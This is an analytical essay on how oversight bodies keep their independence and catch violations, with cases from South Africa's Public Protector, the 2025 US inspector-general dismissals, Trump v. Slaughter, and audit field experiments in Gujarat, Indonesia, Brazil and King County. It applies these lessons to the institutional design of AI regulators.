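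Thuli Madonsela, who took the office in 2009, tested these protections by investigating President Jacob Zuma. Complaints, some from ordinary citizens, alleged that the state was paying for improvements to his private home at Nkandla. In 2014 Madonsela reported that the state had spent over 200 million rand, supposedly on security, and that Zuma should repay part of the cost of features such as a swimming pool, a cattle enclosure and an amphitheatre. Zuma did not pay, and the Assembly, where his African National Congress (ANC) had a majority, accepted a police minister's report that cleared him.

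Opposition parties went to the Constitutional Court, which unanimously held in *Economic Freedom Fighters v Speaker of the National Assembly* (2016) that the Public Protector's remedies were binding unless a court set them aside. It also found that Zuma and the Assembly had violated the constitution. Zuma then repaid 7.8 million rand.

Madonsela kept her job and won, but only because a second independent institution was willing to enforce her findings. Parliament helped the president avoid her decision, so the case is poor evidence that a parliament will reliably defend an overseer it has appointed.

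The office's next holder, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, was appointed in 2016, when the ANC held 249 of the Assembly's 400 seats, enough to reach the 60% threshold for an appointment without any other party. Courts later overturned several of her reports, including one in which she tried to change the central bank's constitutional mandate. In 2019 the Constitutional Court upheld an order that she personally pay part of the costs of that case.

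President Cyril Ramaphosa suspended Mkhwebane in June 2022. The Assembly had already begun the process of removing her, but she had also sent him 31 questions two days earlier about a theft of foreign currency from his farm. A High Court thought the suspension might have been retaliation and set it aside, but the Constitutional Court reversed that ruling. In September 2023 the Assembly voted 318 to 34 to remove her, with 267 votes needed. She was the first head of a Chapter 9 institution to lose office this way.

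The constitution made dismissal difficult, so removing an overseer whom the courts had repeatedly criticised took years, and she was near the end of her term when it happened. It also set a higher threshold for removing a Public Protector than for choosing one. A party with 62% of the seats could choose a Public Protector alone but could not remove one alone, so a sitting overseer was better protected than the choice of the next.

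Governments can also control an overseer less visibly, through its funding. In *New National Party v Government of the Republic of South Africa* (1999), the Constitutional Court held that parliament, not the executive, should decide how much money the Electoral Commission reasonably needed, after giving the commission a chance to defend its request. South Africa's Auditor-General relies mainly on fees from the public bodies it audits, which makes it less dependent on annual budget decisions. But some municipalities have failed to pay on time, so audited bodies can still put pressure on the Auditor-General.

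### The American dismissals of 2025

The United States has relied heavily on inspectors general, who investigate fraud, waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. President Donald Trump dismissed 17 of them on 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* reports that the dismissals included the inspectors general of all but two cabinet agencies. The eight who later sued had each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Agency heads then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Storch v. Hegseth*.

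In his first term, Trump removed inspectors general with no explanation beyond a "loss of confidence". In response, Congress tried in 2022 to make such removals harder by requiring 30 days' notice and a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", as Law & Crime reports. The 2025 removal emails included neither the notice nor the rationale.

In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes concluded that the president had almost certainly broken this law, but she refused to reinstate the eight because he could then notify Congress and lawfully remove them 30 days later. Reyes put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had ruled on the president's power to dismiss officials. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare their requests for a final judgment, so the inspectors general could still win some other remedy, such as back pay.

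The notice rule was supposed to give Congress time to object. It failed because the president could ignore it and no court was willing to reinstate the overseer. A law might work better if it voided any dismissal without notice and let the overseer keep full access in the meantime, but a president could challenge it as unconstitutional.

America First Legal, a conservative advocacy group, had filed a brief in the case on behalf of a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation, supporting the president. The group argued that presidents can remove their appointees at will, and that reinstating the eight would make the executive branch less accountable.

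The privacy board lost its quorum in the same month, when Trump dismissed its three Democratic members and left one Republican, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. The board needs three members for many of its tasks, including starting new projects. Trump could therefore stop much of the board's work without abolishing it, cutting its budget or replacing anyone.

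Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and in May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled their removal unlawful. The 2007 law did not explicitly limit the president's power to dismiss members, but the court inferred a limit from the board's structure and purpose. Congress had, for example, deleted a sentence under which members served "at the pleasure of the President".

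Six weeks later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended that decision in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). It reasoned that Congress must use very clear language to restrict a president's power to remove officials. Judges had sometimes inferred a restriction, but only for bodies that decide cases like a court, and the privacy board only analyses and advises. LeBlanc and Felten pointed out that the board could not do its job without a quorum. The court replied that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about other agencies and had still allowed the removals.

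In October 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold to wait for the Supreme Court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The case was still undecided on 13 November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to side with the dismissed members. By then, nearly two years had passed since the dismissals, or nearly a third of a six-year term. A fixed term offers limited protection if a lawsuit to enforce it can take that long.

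### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The other courts were waiting for a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. A 1914 statute gives its five commissioners seven-year terms and lets the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance.

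On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the restriction on the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission was unconstitutional. It overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the same restriction.

Chief Justice John Roberts's argument for the majority is partly about democracy. The constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who cannot carry out every law alone and so needs subordinates. If the president cannot remove them, voters cannot hold the president responsible for what they do. Roberts quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", because each official can blame the others. He also quotes Madison's 1789 description of a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officials to the president,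 and from the president to the community.

The majority also denied that independent agencies are free of politics. Protecting commissioners from the president often makes them more dependent on Congress, which controls their budgets and writes their statutes. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, added that William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, seemed to have got the job more through party loyalty than expertise.

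In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the constitution does not address removal and so leaves the matter mainly to Congress and the president, who had together created agencies of this kind for about 140 years. Some work, such as supervising nuclear energy or the safety of consumer products, should depend on expertise and not only on who holds office. She quoted the 1935 court's observation that someone who serves at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence". After the dismissals, the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans.

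The two sides also disagree about Madison. The dissent cites his 1789 remark that there might be strong reasons why the comptroller of the Treasury, whose work was partly judicial, should not serve at the president's pleasure. The majority answers that Madison proposed a fixed term that the president could cut short.

Roberts's argument resembles Finer's, although Finer wanted officials to answer to elected representatives in general and Roberts wants them to answer to the president. The argument is stronger for an agency that makes rules than for one that investigates the government. Voters can see the FTC's rules and judge a president by them, but they can judge a president by an inspector general's findings only if the inspector general stays in office long enough to publish them. Elections are also a limited check, because voters have a single vote with which to judge everything a president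 has done, and a president in a second term cannot run again.

But under the dissent's approach, a president could remove commissioners only for serious misconduct, so voters who elected a new president to change an agency's policies might have to wait years for the commissioners' terms to end. Sotomayor values the agencies' expertise and party balance, but neither gives voters a way to reverse a lawful decision that most of the public opposes.

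Gorsuch added that Congress gave these agencies wide powers to make rules and judge disputes when it thought the president could not control them, and that the president now controls those powers too. He would return them to Congress and the courts. He also noted that some agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, never had explicit protection in law, yet until 2026 had generally operated as if they did. Such a custom can protect an overseer for decades, but only while presidents choose to follow it.

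The decision does not cover every official. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the majority left open the position of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and in a separate ruling the court voted 5–4 to let Fed governor Lisa Cook stay while her case continued. The majority also left open the status of certain specialised courts. It recognised that some offices may have no executive power, and cited an earlier case about powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that assist Congress.

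This last exception could matter most for oversight bodies. A body that only investigates and reports to Congress has a better claim to protection from the president than one that can fine a company or stop it from releasing a model. The privacy board mostly investigates and reports, but it belongs to the executive branch and advises the president as well as Congress, so its position is unclear. On 17 November 2026 the D.C. Circuit considered what the ruling meant for the dismissed members of two smaller government boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

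The Supreme Court has shown little interest in settling the remaining cases quickly. The day after the decision, it refused to hear an appeal from a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. It later refused to hear the case of Gwynne Wilcox, who was dismissed from the National Labor Relations Board, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*. Each refusal left in place a lower court's decision allowing the dismissal.

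### One person who can dismiss them all

The 17 inspectors general worked in different agencies, had their own staff and investigated different people, so by most of the usual measures they were separate. But the same president could dismiss them all, and did so in one evening. The privacy board had a different task, a bipartisan membership and its own statute, but it stopped functioning within days of the dismissals for the same reason. This was a common-cause failure, because one person had the power to dismiss members of all these bodies.

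Suppose each officeholder has a 10% chance in any year of deciding to get rid of inconvenient overseers. If one officeholder can dismiss the heads of three oversight bodies, the public has a 10% chance of losing all three that year. If each body answers to a different officeholder, and the three decide independently, the chance is 0.1%.

Dividing the power raises the chance of losing at least one body from 10% to 27.1%. This is usually worthwhile if the surviving bodies can take over the work, but not if each body has a task that no other can do. In practice, the three decisions would not be independent, because a party that controls the presidency and the legislature could remove overseers through both.

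The threat of dismissal can weaken oversight even by directors who keep their jobs. If one oversight body's director is dismissed after criticising a government AI system, the directors of other bodies learn what may happen to them. They might then avoid the subject without consulting one another, and their silence would look like independent confirmation that nothing was wrong.

In the United States, an overseer's powers affect who may dismiss it. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official removable by Congress could not exercise executive power. The comptroller general, who leads GAO and whom Congress can remove for specified causes, therefore could not decide the budget cuts at issue. After *Slaughter*, an official who does exercise executive power must generally be removable by the president. A federal body that can order an AI company to stop will therefore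 probably answer to the president, while a body that answers to Congress can investigate and report but not give the order.

A designer could respond by creating one body of each kind. The president could dismiss the head of the first but could not stop the second from telling Congress and the public what the first had ignored. State governments could add a third, since *Slaughter* concerns the US president's powers, not governors'. No single person could close all three, though none would be entirely safe from politics.

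Quorum rules deserve as much attention as removal rules. The dismissals would have done less damage if the privacy board's remaining member had been able to continue existing investigations and publish what the board had already found. A lone member from the president's party might be a weak overseer, but the staff's evidence could still reach Congress. Career deputies who automatically take over from a dismissed director would provide similar protection.

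### Whom the public trusts

Surveys suggest that Americans want independent checks on AI but have little confidence in the institutions that might provide them. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 US adults. When asked who should test the safety of AI systems, 72% chose independent experts, more than chose the government or AI companies.

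*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports on surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts conducted in 2024. Among the public, 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none that companies would develop and use it responsibly. The shares among experts were only slightly lower, at 53% and 55%.

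Another Pew survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Trust in one's own government ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece.

These answers probably reflect respondents' politics more than the regulators themselves. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and Republican-leaning respondents trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning respondents. The survey took place a few months after a Republican became president. Both groups were judging the same government with the same powers, and few people in either could have known how well its AI evaluators did their work.

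"Independent experts" is also an easy phrase to support because it specifies no organisation, budget or appointing officer. Respondents did not have to decide what should happen when the experts disagreed with an elected government. Support could fall once the experts blocked a popular product.

An overseer's legitimacy depends on public approval, but also on whether it has lawful authority, follows fair procedures, and lets people challenge its decisions. Even high and stable approval would not be enough, because a majority might approve of a body that secretly searched the homes of an unpopular minority, and their approval would not give it the right to do so. An overseer may also lose much of the public's approval by doing exactly what the law requires, such as investigating a popular president.

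Public approval is an even worse measure of competence. The public hears about false alarms because the accused company complains, but it rarely hears about violations that inspectors miss. An inspectorate that never finds anything makes few enemies, so it could be more popular than one that finds most violations and sometimes accuses an innocent company.

Citizens' assemblies give ordinary people time, evidence and a chance to question experts, to help them form more informed opinions. In 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, the Belgian government convened a panel of 60 residents chosen by lot, who spent three weekends discussing what the EU should do about AI. The panel could make recommendations, but it had no power to inspect a company or require the government to act.

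Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually send invitations to a large random sample, then draw lots among those who accept so that the final group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. If 10,000 invitations produce 300 volunteers, the organisers can easily find 60 with the right mix of ages, but people who volunteer to spend three weekends on AI may be unusually worried or enthusiastic about it, which is harder to correct for.

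The lottery also needs an overseer. In 2018 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 ordinary members, discovered that a recruiter for its polling company had found seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of knocking on randomly chosen doors. There was no sign that anyone was trying to influence the assembly, but someone who wanted to could have used the same method. An AI company that wanted friendly jurors would find it easier to corrupt the selection than to persuade the members afterwards.

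An assembly is well suited to questions of value, such as how many false alarms people would accept to prevent one dangerous release. But its members cannot learn from expert presentations how many violations an inspectorate misses, because somebody has to recheck the inspectors' work to find out.

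## Field experiments on auditors and inspectors

In 2009 and 2010, researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who chose, paid and rechecked the pollution auditors at about half of several hundred factories. They picked those factories by lottery, so any later difference between the two groups should come from the new rules. Researchers in Indonesia and Brazil used similar lotteries to test whether government audits reduce theft from public funds.

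### Who pays the auditor

Gujarat's High Court created the state's pollution audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the system in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Each highly polluting plant had to hire and pay a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since an audit firm could not examine the same plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

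A plant that wanted a favourable report could shop around for an auditor who would write one. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and mostly ignored them. Factory owners then asked the court to abolish the audits for that reason, but the court refused.

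The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For the 233 plants that the lottery selected, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to make unannounced back-checks on 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
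- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants that were still under the old rules, without warning their auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, these auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit and 73% of plants as between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

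The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still put 39% of plants just below the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants where they had the new incentives, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new rules than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

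Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit. Honest reports seem to have reduced pollution only where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

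The experiment cannot show how much the back-checks contributed, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. Testing every combination of the four changes would have left about 30 plants in each of 16 groups, too few for reliable comparisons. The effect of each change probably also depends on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor who expected back-checks would have some reason to be honest but would gain customers by being lenient. With random assignment but no back-checks, an auditor could take the flat fee, skip the measurements and accept a bribe from the plant.

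There is some weaker evidence on the separate parts of the new rules. Reported pollution at plants under these rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants just when pay for accuracy began. But the researchers did not randomize the starting date across plants, so another change at the same time could have contributed. Auditors at plants under the old rules also reported more accurately after one of their clients had received a surprise back-check. Duflo and colleagues consider this tentative evidence that the risk of a back-check improves accuracy by itself.

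Evidence from finance also suggests that who pays an overseer affects its judgments. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia (2011) of two agencies that rated the same companies. One charged the companies and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business to lose.

The reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, and a rough estimate puts the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. But two years may be too short to judge the reforms. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors, and the experiment included no routine check on the back-checkers.

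### Auditors and villagers

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared government audits with wider public participation in 608 Indonesian villages. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme, typically about $8,800 per project. An elected team bought the materials, hired the workers and had to explain its spending at three public meetings.

Government auditors normally visited about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly selected areas where auditors would visit every project, and the 283 villages there learned this before construction began. The auditors would also read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so a dishonest official risked public disgrace even without prosecution.

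Olken measured the theft independently of these auditors. A separate team of engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The researchers also built four short roads to find out how much material disappears during honest construction. They compared their estimate of each road's cost with the amount the village said it had spent.

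About 28% of road spending was missing in villages with the normal audit risk, compared with 19% in villages that were certain of an audit. Most of Olken's other estimates also show a fall of about eight percentage points, though one shows a fall of only 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. Some corruption may have shifted to hiring, which the auditors did not examine. Relatives of village officials and project leaders were more likely to get paid work on the road if the village expected an audit.

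Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as incomplete receipts or a badly kept ledger. These problems could embarrass an official but rarely provided enough evidence to prosecute.

Olken also tested two ways to involve more of the public in randomly chosen villages. In some villages, researchers arranged for 300 or 500 written invitations to each meeting, which raised attendance by about 40%. In others, villagers also received anonymous comment forms, and a researcher read a summary of their answers at the meeting. Each measure reduced missing spending by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

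The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but did not reduce missing materials, which accounted for far more of the cost. This may be because workers who exposed stolen wages could get their own money back, while villagers who exposed stolen gravel would share a slightly better road with everyone else, including people who had stayed at home. Villagers' ignorance is a less likely explanation, because their suspicions of corruption matched overpricing of materials better than they matched missing wages.

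The comment forms reduced missing spending only in villages where schools distributed them, and some of those estimates were not statistically significant. When neighbourhood heads distributed the forms, the comments were more favourable even though more money was missing. The heads had apparently given the forms to people who supported the project.

These results are discouraging for any plan that relies on citizens to find violations. The villagers could walk along the road and talk to the people who built it, whereas citizens overseeing an AI company would see almost none of its work. People who are harmed themselves, like the workers who had lost wages, have good reason to report it, but few people have as strong a personal reason to look for a danger that threatens everyone equally. The results from the comment forms also suggest that an organisation under investigation should not choose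 which citizens give evidence.

Citizens may be more useful for acting on what professional auditors find. The audits had their largest effect in villages where the head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6% in those villages. Election dates were not randomly assigned, so these villages may have differed in other ways. All the villages already held public meetings, so the experiment cannot show the effect of introducing participation where there was none.

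### Who punishes after an audit

Prosecutions of village officials were rare in Indonesia. In Brazil, the courts and police seem to have mattered more than voters. Since 2003 the federal comptroller-general's office has held public lotteries to choose municipalities for audit. It sends 10 to 15 auditors to each one for one or two weeks to check its use of federal money. At one school, auditors found that pupils had gone a year without the lunches that the municipality had received money to provide.

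By February 2015 the office had audited 1,949 municipalities, 272 of them more than once. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, measured the effect of an earlier audit by comparing, within each lottery, municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Auditors found about 8% fewer acts of corruption in the previously audited municipalities, but no clear difference in ordinary mismanagement.

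An earlier audit does not make a municipality more likely to be drawn in a later lottery, so it is not obvious why being audited should change anybody's behaviour. Avis and colleagues think mayors were unsure how often the lotteries would take place and learned from experience. The government held seven in some years and one in others. Mayors also seem to have learned from their neighbours. Each additional audit in a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by about 7.5% in places with a local AM radio station, but had no detectable effect in places without local media.

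After an audit, a municipality was about 20% more likely to face legal action, such as a police crackdown or the conviction of its mayor. Mayors can serve only two consecutive terms, so second-term mayors had less reason to worry about voters. Even so, the audits' effect on them was not significantly smaller than the effect on first-term mayors. In a model that Avis and colleagues fitted to the data, fear of legal and other non-electoral consequences explains 72% of the fall in corruption.

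That percentage is uncertain. A simpler comparison suggests that voters' choice of better mayors reduced corruption by only about 2%, but the data are consistent with an effect as large as 15%. The difference between Brazil and Indonesia may simply reflect which penalties were available. A new oversight body might deter nobody if voters never learned of its findings and prosecutors never acted on them.

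The Brazilian study also has a weakness that Olken avoided, because the agency that conducted the earlier audits also measured the later corruption. If mayors had learned to hide corruption better, the auditors would have found less of it even if the actual amount had not changed. Avis and colleagues looked for signs of this and found no shift between types of corruption, and auditors did not find less when they returned to the same areas of spending. These results make concealment a less likely explanation, but the tests cannot detect corruption that the auditors missed both times.

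Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, studied what happens when officials expect an audit. In May 2009, Brazil's comptroller-general's office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their annual risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. The share of audited public purchasing money involved in corruption fell by about 10 percentage points. The threat had no detectable effect on the quality of basic health care or on whether cash-benefit recipients were eligible.

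Regular audits may lose their effect if politicians can predict them. Avis and colleagues describe research in Puerto Rico by Bobonis, Camara Fuertes and Schwabe (2015), in which audit reports published shortly before an election reduced corruption only temporarily. Politicians there could anticipate the audits, whereas in Brazil a lottery determined which mayors were audited.

### Two inspectors on one case

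A trial that began in 2014 in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, tested what happens when two inspectors examine the same case. A lottery assigned half of the county's food safety inspectors to peer review. As Ho describes, each spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly chosen colleague. The pair took turns conducting inspections, scored the violations separately and then discussed their differences.

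Daniel Ho's *Does Peer Review Work?* reports that inspectors looking at the same kitchen at the same moment disagreed 60% of the time. The peer review programme led inspectors to record 17% to 19% more violations when they worked alone. Some of these extra violations may have been false alarms, since nobody had a list of the true violations.

In Olken's experiment, the government auditors and the independent engineers filled in identical checklists about the same roads, but their judgements of physical quality agreed only weakly. Within the same area, a village that scored one standard deviation higher with the auditors scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher with the engineers.

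The auditors' scores for paperwork, however, did help predict theft. Villages that scored one standard deviation higher on paperwork had about 5.5 percentage points less missing spending, while the auditors' scores for the road itself did not predict missing spending. This is mildly encouraging for back-checks that rely on records alone, although companies could learn to fabricate flawless records.

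When inspectors often disagree, a second inspector can add information, but a back-check may also punish an honest inspector for an ordinary difference of judgement. In response, King County used the disagreements to train its staff. Training makes inspectors more consistent, which is fairer to restaurants, but they could also all learn the same mistake.

| Experiment | Design | Treatment | Measured outcome | Effect |
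|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, pollution audits | 473 plants, about half chosen at random | Random assignment, central payment, back-checks and later pay for accuracy | Auditors' readings compared with back-checks; pollution in a later survey | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance; pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower |
| Indonesia, government audits | 608 villages, with audits assigned at random by area | Audit risk raised from 4% to 100% | Missing spending, estimated by independent engineers | About 8 percentage points less missing |
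| Indonesia, public participation | The same villages, in a separate lottery | Invitations to meetings, with or without comment forms | The same | 1.5 to 3 points less missing, not statistically significant |
| Brazil, earlier audits | Municipalities chosen by public lottery | An audit in an earlier lottery | Corruption found by the same audit agency | About 8% less corruption |
| Brazil, threat of an audit | 120 municipalities given a warning | Annual audit risk raised by about 20 points | Corruption in purchasing, health care and cash benefits | About 10 points less purchasing money involved in corruption; no detectable effect on the other two |
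| King County, food inspections | Half of the inspectors chosen at random | Weekly joint visits with separate scoring | Disagreements and violations recorded | Disagreement 60% of the time; 17% to 19% more violations recorded |

### Applying the results to advanced technology

A back-checker in Gujarat could return to the same chimney a few days later and measure the same pollutant. In one way, an AI model is easier to recheck, because a developer can preserve an exact copy, while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But while scientists agree on how to measure sulphur dioxide, there is less agreement on how to establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since a test may miss the ability only because the tester did not find the right way to bring it out.

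Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures, so it made sense to reward auditors whose readings matched the back-checkers'. If a back-checker of AI models used a poor test, the same payment rule would penalise an auditor who used a better one. Auditors would soon learn to copy the back-checker's methods, and the system would lose the variety of methods that helps different bodies catch different violations. It would be safer to have somebody examine the evidence behind a disagreement before cutting anyone's pay.

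Violations were also common in these experiments. Over 40% of the back-checked readings at Gujarat plants under the old rules were above the legal limit, so a modest number of back-checks could reveal which auditors were lying. Suppose instead that inspectors examine 40 AI models a year and that one model in 50 hides a serious violation. Back-checkers would come across such a violation about once every six years if they re-examined a fifth of the models, and only about every 15 months even if they re-examined all 40.

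Nobody could set an inspector's pay using so few cases. Back-checkers could judge inspectors on things that come up more often, such as whether they noticed gaps in a company's safety records. But an inspector who is good at finding missing records may be bad at finding a dangerous ability that the company has not noticed.

There would also be fewer overseers. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, so random assignment could break up cosy relationships. According to Elias and Ho's *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, King County had 11,000 food establishments, which gave inspectors plenty of cases on which to compare their judgements. With only three oversight bodies, neither random assignment nor the rotation of auditors that Olken suggests would keep an overseer and a developer apart for long.

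A fair fee may also be hard to set. The Gujarat researchers could work out the price of a visit and a fixed set of laboratory tests, then add a small profit. A search for unknown dangers in an AI model has no natural end, so a flat fee would tempt the auditor to stop early.

In all three countries, the people under audit were weaker than the government that could punish them. Gujarat's regulator could have a factory's electricity cut off, and Brazil's federal police could arrest a mayor. A large AI company, by contrast, may have better experts than its regulator, and the government may rely on its products. None of the auditors had to examine the government that funded their audits, so the experiments are poor evidence of what an oversight body would do if the government funding it were using AI dangerously.

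None of these experiments tested several permanent bodies that monitor each other. In Gujarat, the colleges checked the auditors, but not the reverse. King County's inspectors reviewed each other, but they all worked for the same department. In *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, Ho and Ouellette (2020) recruited 336 scientific experts to comment on US patent applications, but the experts advised the patent office and did not form a second body with its own powers.

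A government with two inspectorates could test part of the idea without creating a new institution. It could choose cases at random for a second inspection and tell the first inspectorate about the second visit in only half of them. If the first inspectorate found fewer violations when it knew the other was coming, it was probably leaving the work to the other. If it found more, knowing about the second visit was probably making it more careful. A trial of a year or two could measure this, but the inspectorates might take much longer to learn to protect each other.

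## How audit agencies, courts and inspectorates compare

Two inspectorates might take decades to learn to protect each other, longer than any field experiment has lasted. The records of permanent institutions cover much longer periods. They are harder to interpret than an experiment because nobody assigned the institutions' rules at random, but they include rare failures that a two-year trial would probably miss.

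The table compares an audit agency (GAO), the American courts, and two types of inspectorate. The inspectorates are the US inspectors general and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

| | Audit agency | Court | Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts an inquiry | Mostly orders and requests from Congress | Somebody brings a case | The inspectorate's own plan, a tip or a complaint |
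| Access to evidence | Government records, though officials may resist | Whatever the parties present or the judge orders them to produce | Direct access to sites, files and staff, within limits set by law or treaty |
| Expertise | Auditors, with specialists in research methods and law | Judges who handle many subjects and rely on the parties' experts | Specialists in one agency or technology |
| Speed | Usually months, sometimes over a year | Days for an urgent order, years for an appeal | Little or no notice for some inspections, over a year for a large investigation |
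| Power to compel | Can sue for records; cannot enforce recommendations | Binding orders | Can demand evidence; usually relies on others to punish |
| Publication | Most reports are public | Most decisions are public; surveillance orders are secret | Inspectors general publish many reports; the IAEA keeps most site findings confidential |
| Who reviews its errors | Foreign audit agencies, every few years | Higher courts, if the loser appeals | Other inspectors general, or a second nuclear inspectorate at the same site |

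Audit agencies, courts and inspectorates already have someone to review their errors. But some reviewers see only the evidence the original body collected, and some learn of an error only if a particular person has a reason to report it.

### Audit agencies that review each other

GAO mostly investigates what Congress asks it to investigate. In 2022, 49% of its audit products came from requirements in laws and committee reports and 38% from congressional requests, according to GAO's *International Peer Review of the Performance and Financial Audit Practices* (2023). GAO's head, the comptroller general, started the other 13%, partly to press agencies to carry out earlier recommendations. GAO therefore has little room to investigate a danger that no committee has noticed.

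GAO cannot make anybody act on its findings. It reported repeatedly on serious financial problems at the Department of Defense, but by 2023 auditors had been unable for 26 years to give an opinion on the federal government's combined accounts, in large part because of those problems. GAO can sue for records, but when it sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 for records of his energy task force, a judge dismissed the case and GAO did not appeal.

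Supreme audit institutions, the highest public auditors in their countries, review each other's work. The team that reviewed the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2023 had nine members, from Norway, Canada, New Zealand and Sweden. It worked under a written agreement between GAO and Norway's audit office, and began by comparing GAO's quality-control rules with the US government's auditing standards. The team spent two weeks at GAO in January and two in March, interviewing managers and audit teams and watching senior staff decide which audits to accept. It also spoke to congressional staff. It checked the files of 24 performance audits and three financial audits to see whether the auditors had followed the rules, and examined three performance audits in more depth, including the evidence behind their main findings. It discussed its draft with GAO and published the final report in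 September. *GUID 1900 Peer Review Guidelines* (2025), published by INTOSAI, the international association of these institutions, sets out similar stages for reviews elsewhere, followed by a check on whether the recommendations led to changes.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) passed its review. The review team suggested that it tell Congress more about when work would start, record more clearly who was responsible for one large audit, and better explain the standards it uses to judge agencies. Most suggestions left over from earlier reviews were about clear writing and communication. This advice is useful, but the public cannot learn from it how often GAO overlooks serious waste or fraud.

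The review team chose its 27 audits, about 4% of the year's products, by judgement instead of at random, so it could not use them to estimate an error rate. It also relied on GAO's files and staff, and did not do a back-check, which would have meant returning to the audited agencies to look for problems that GAO had missed.

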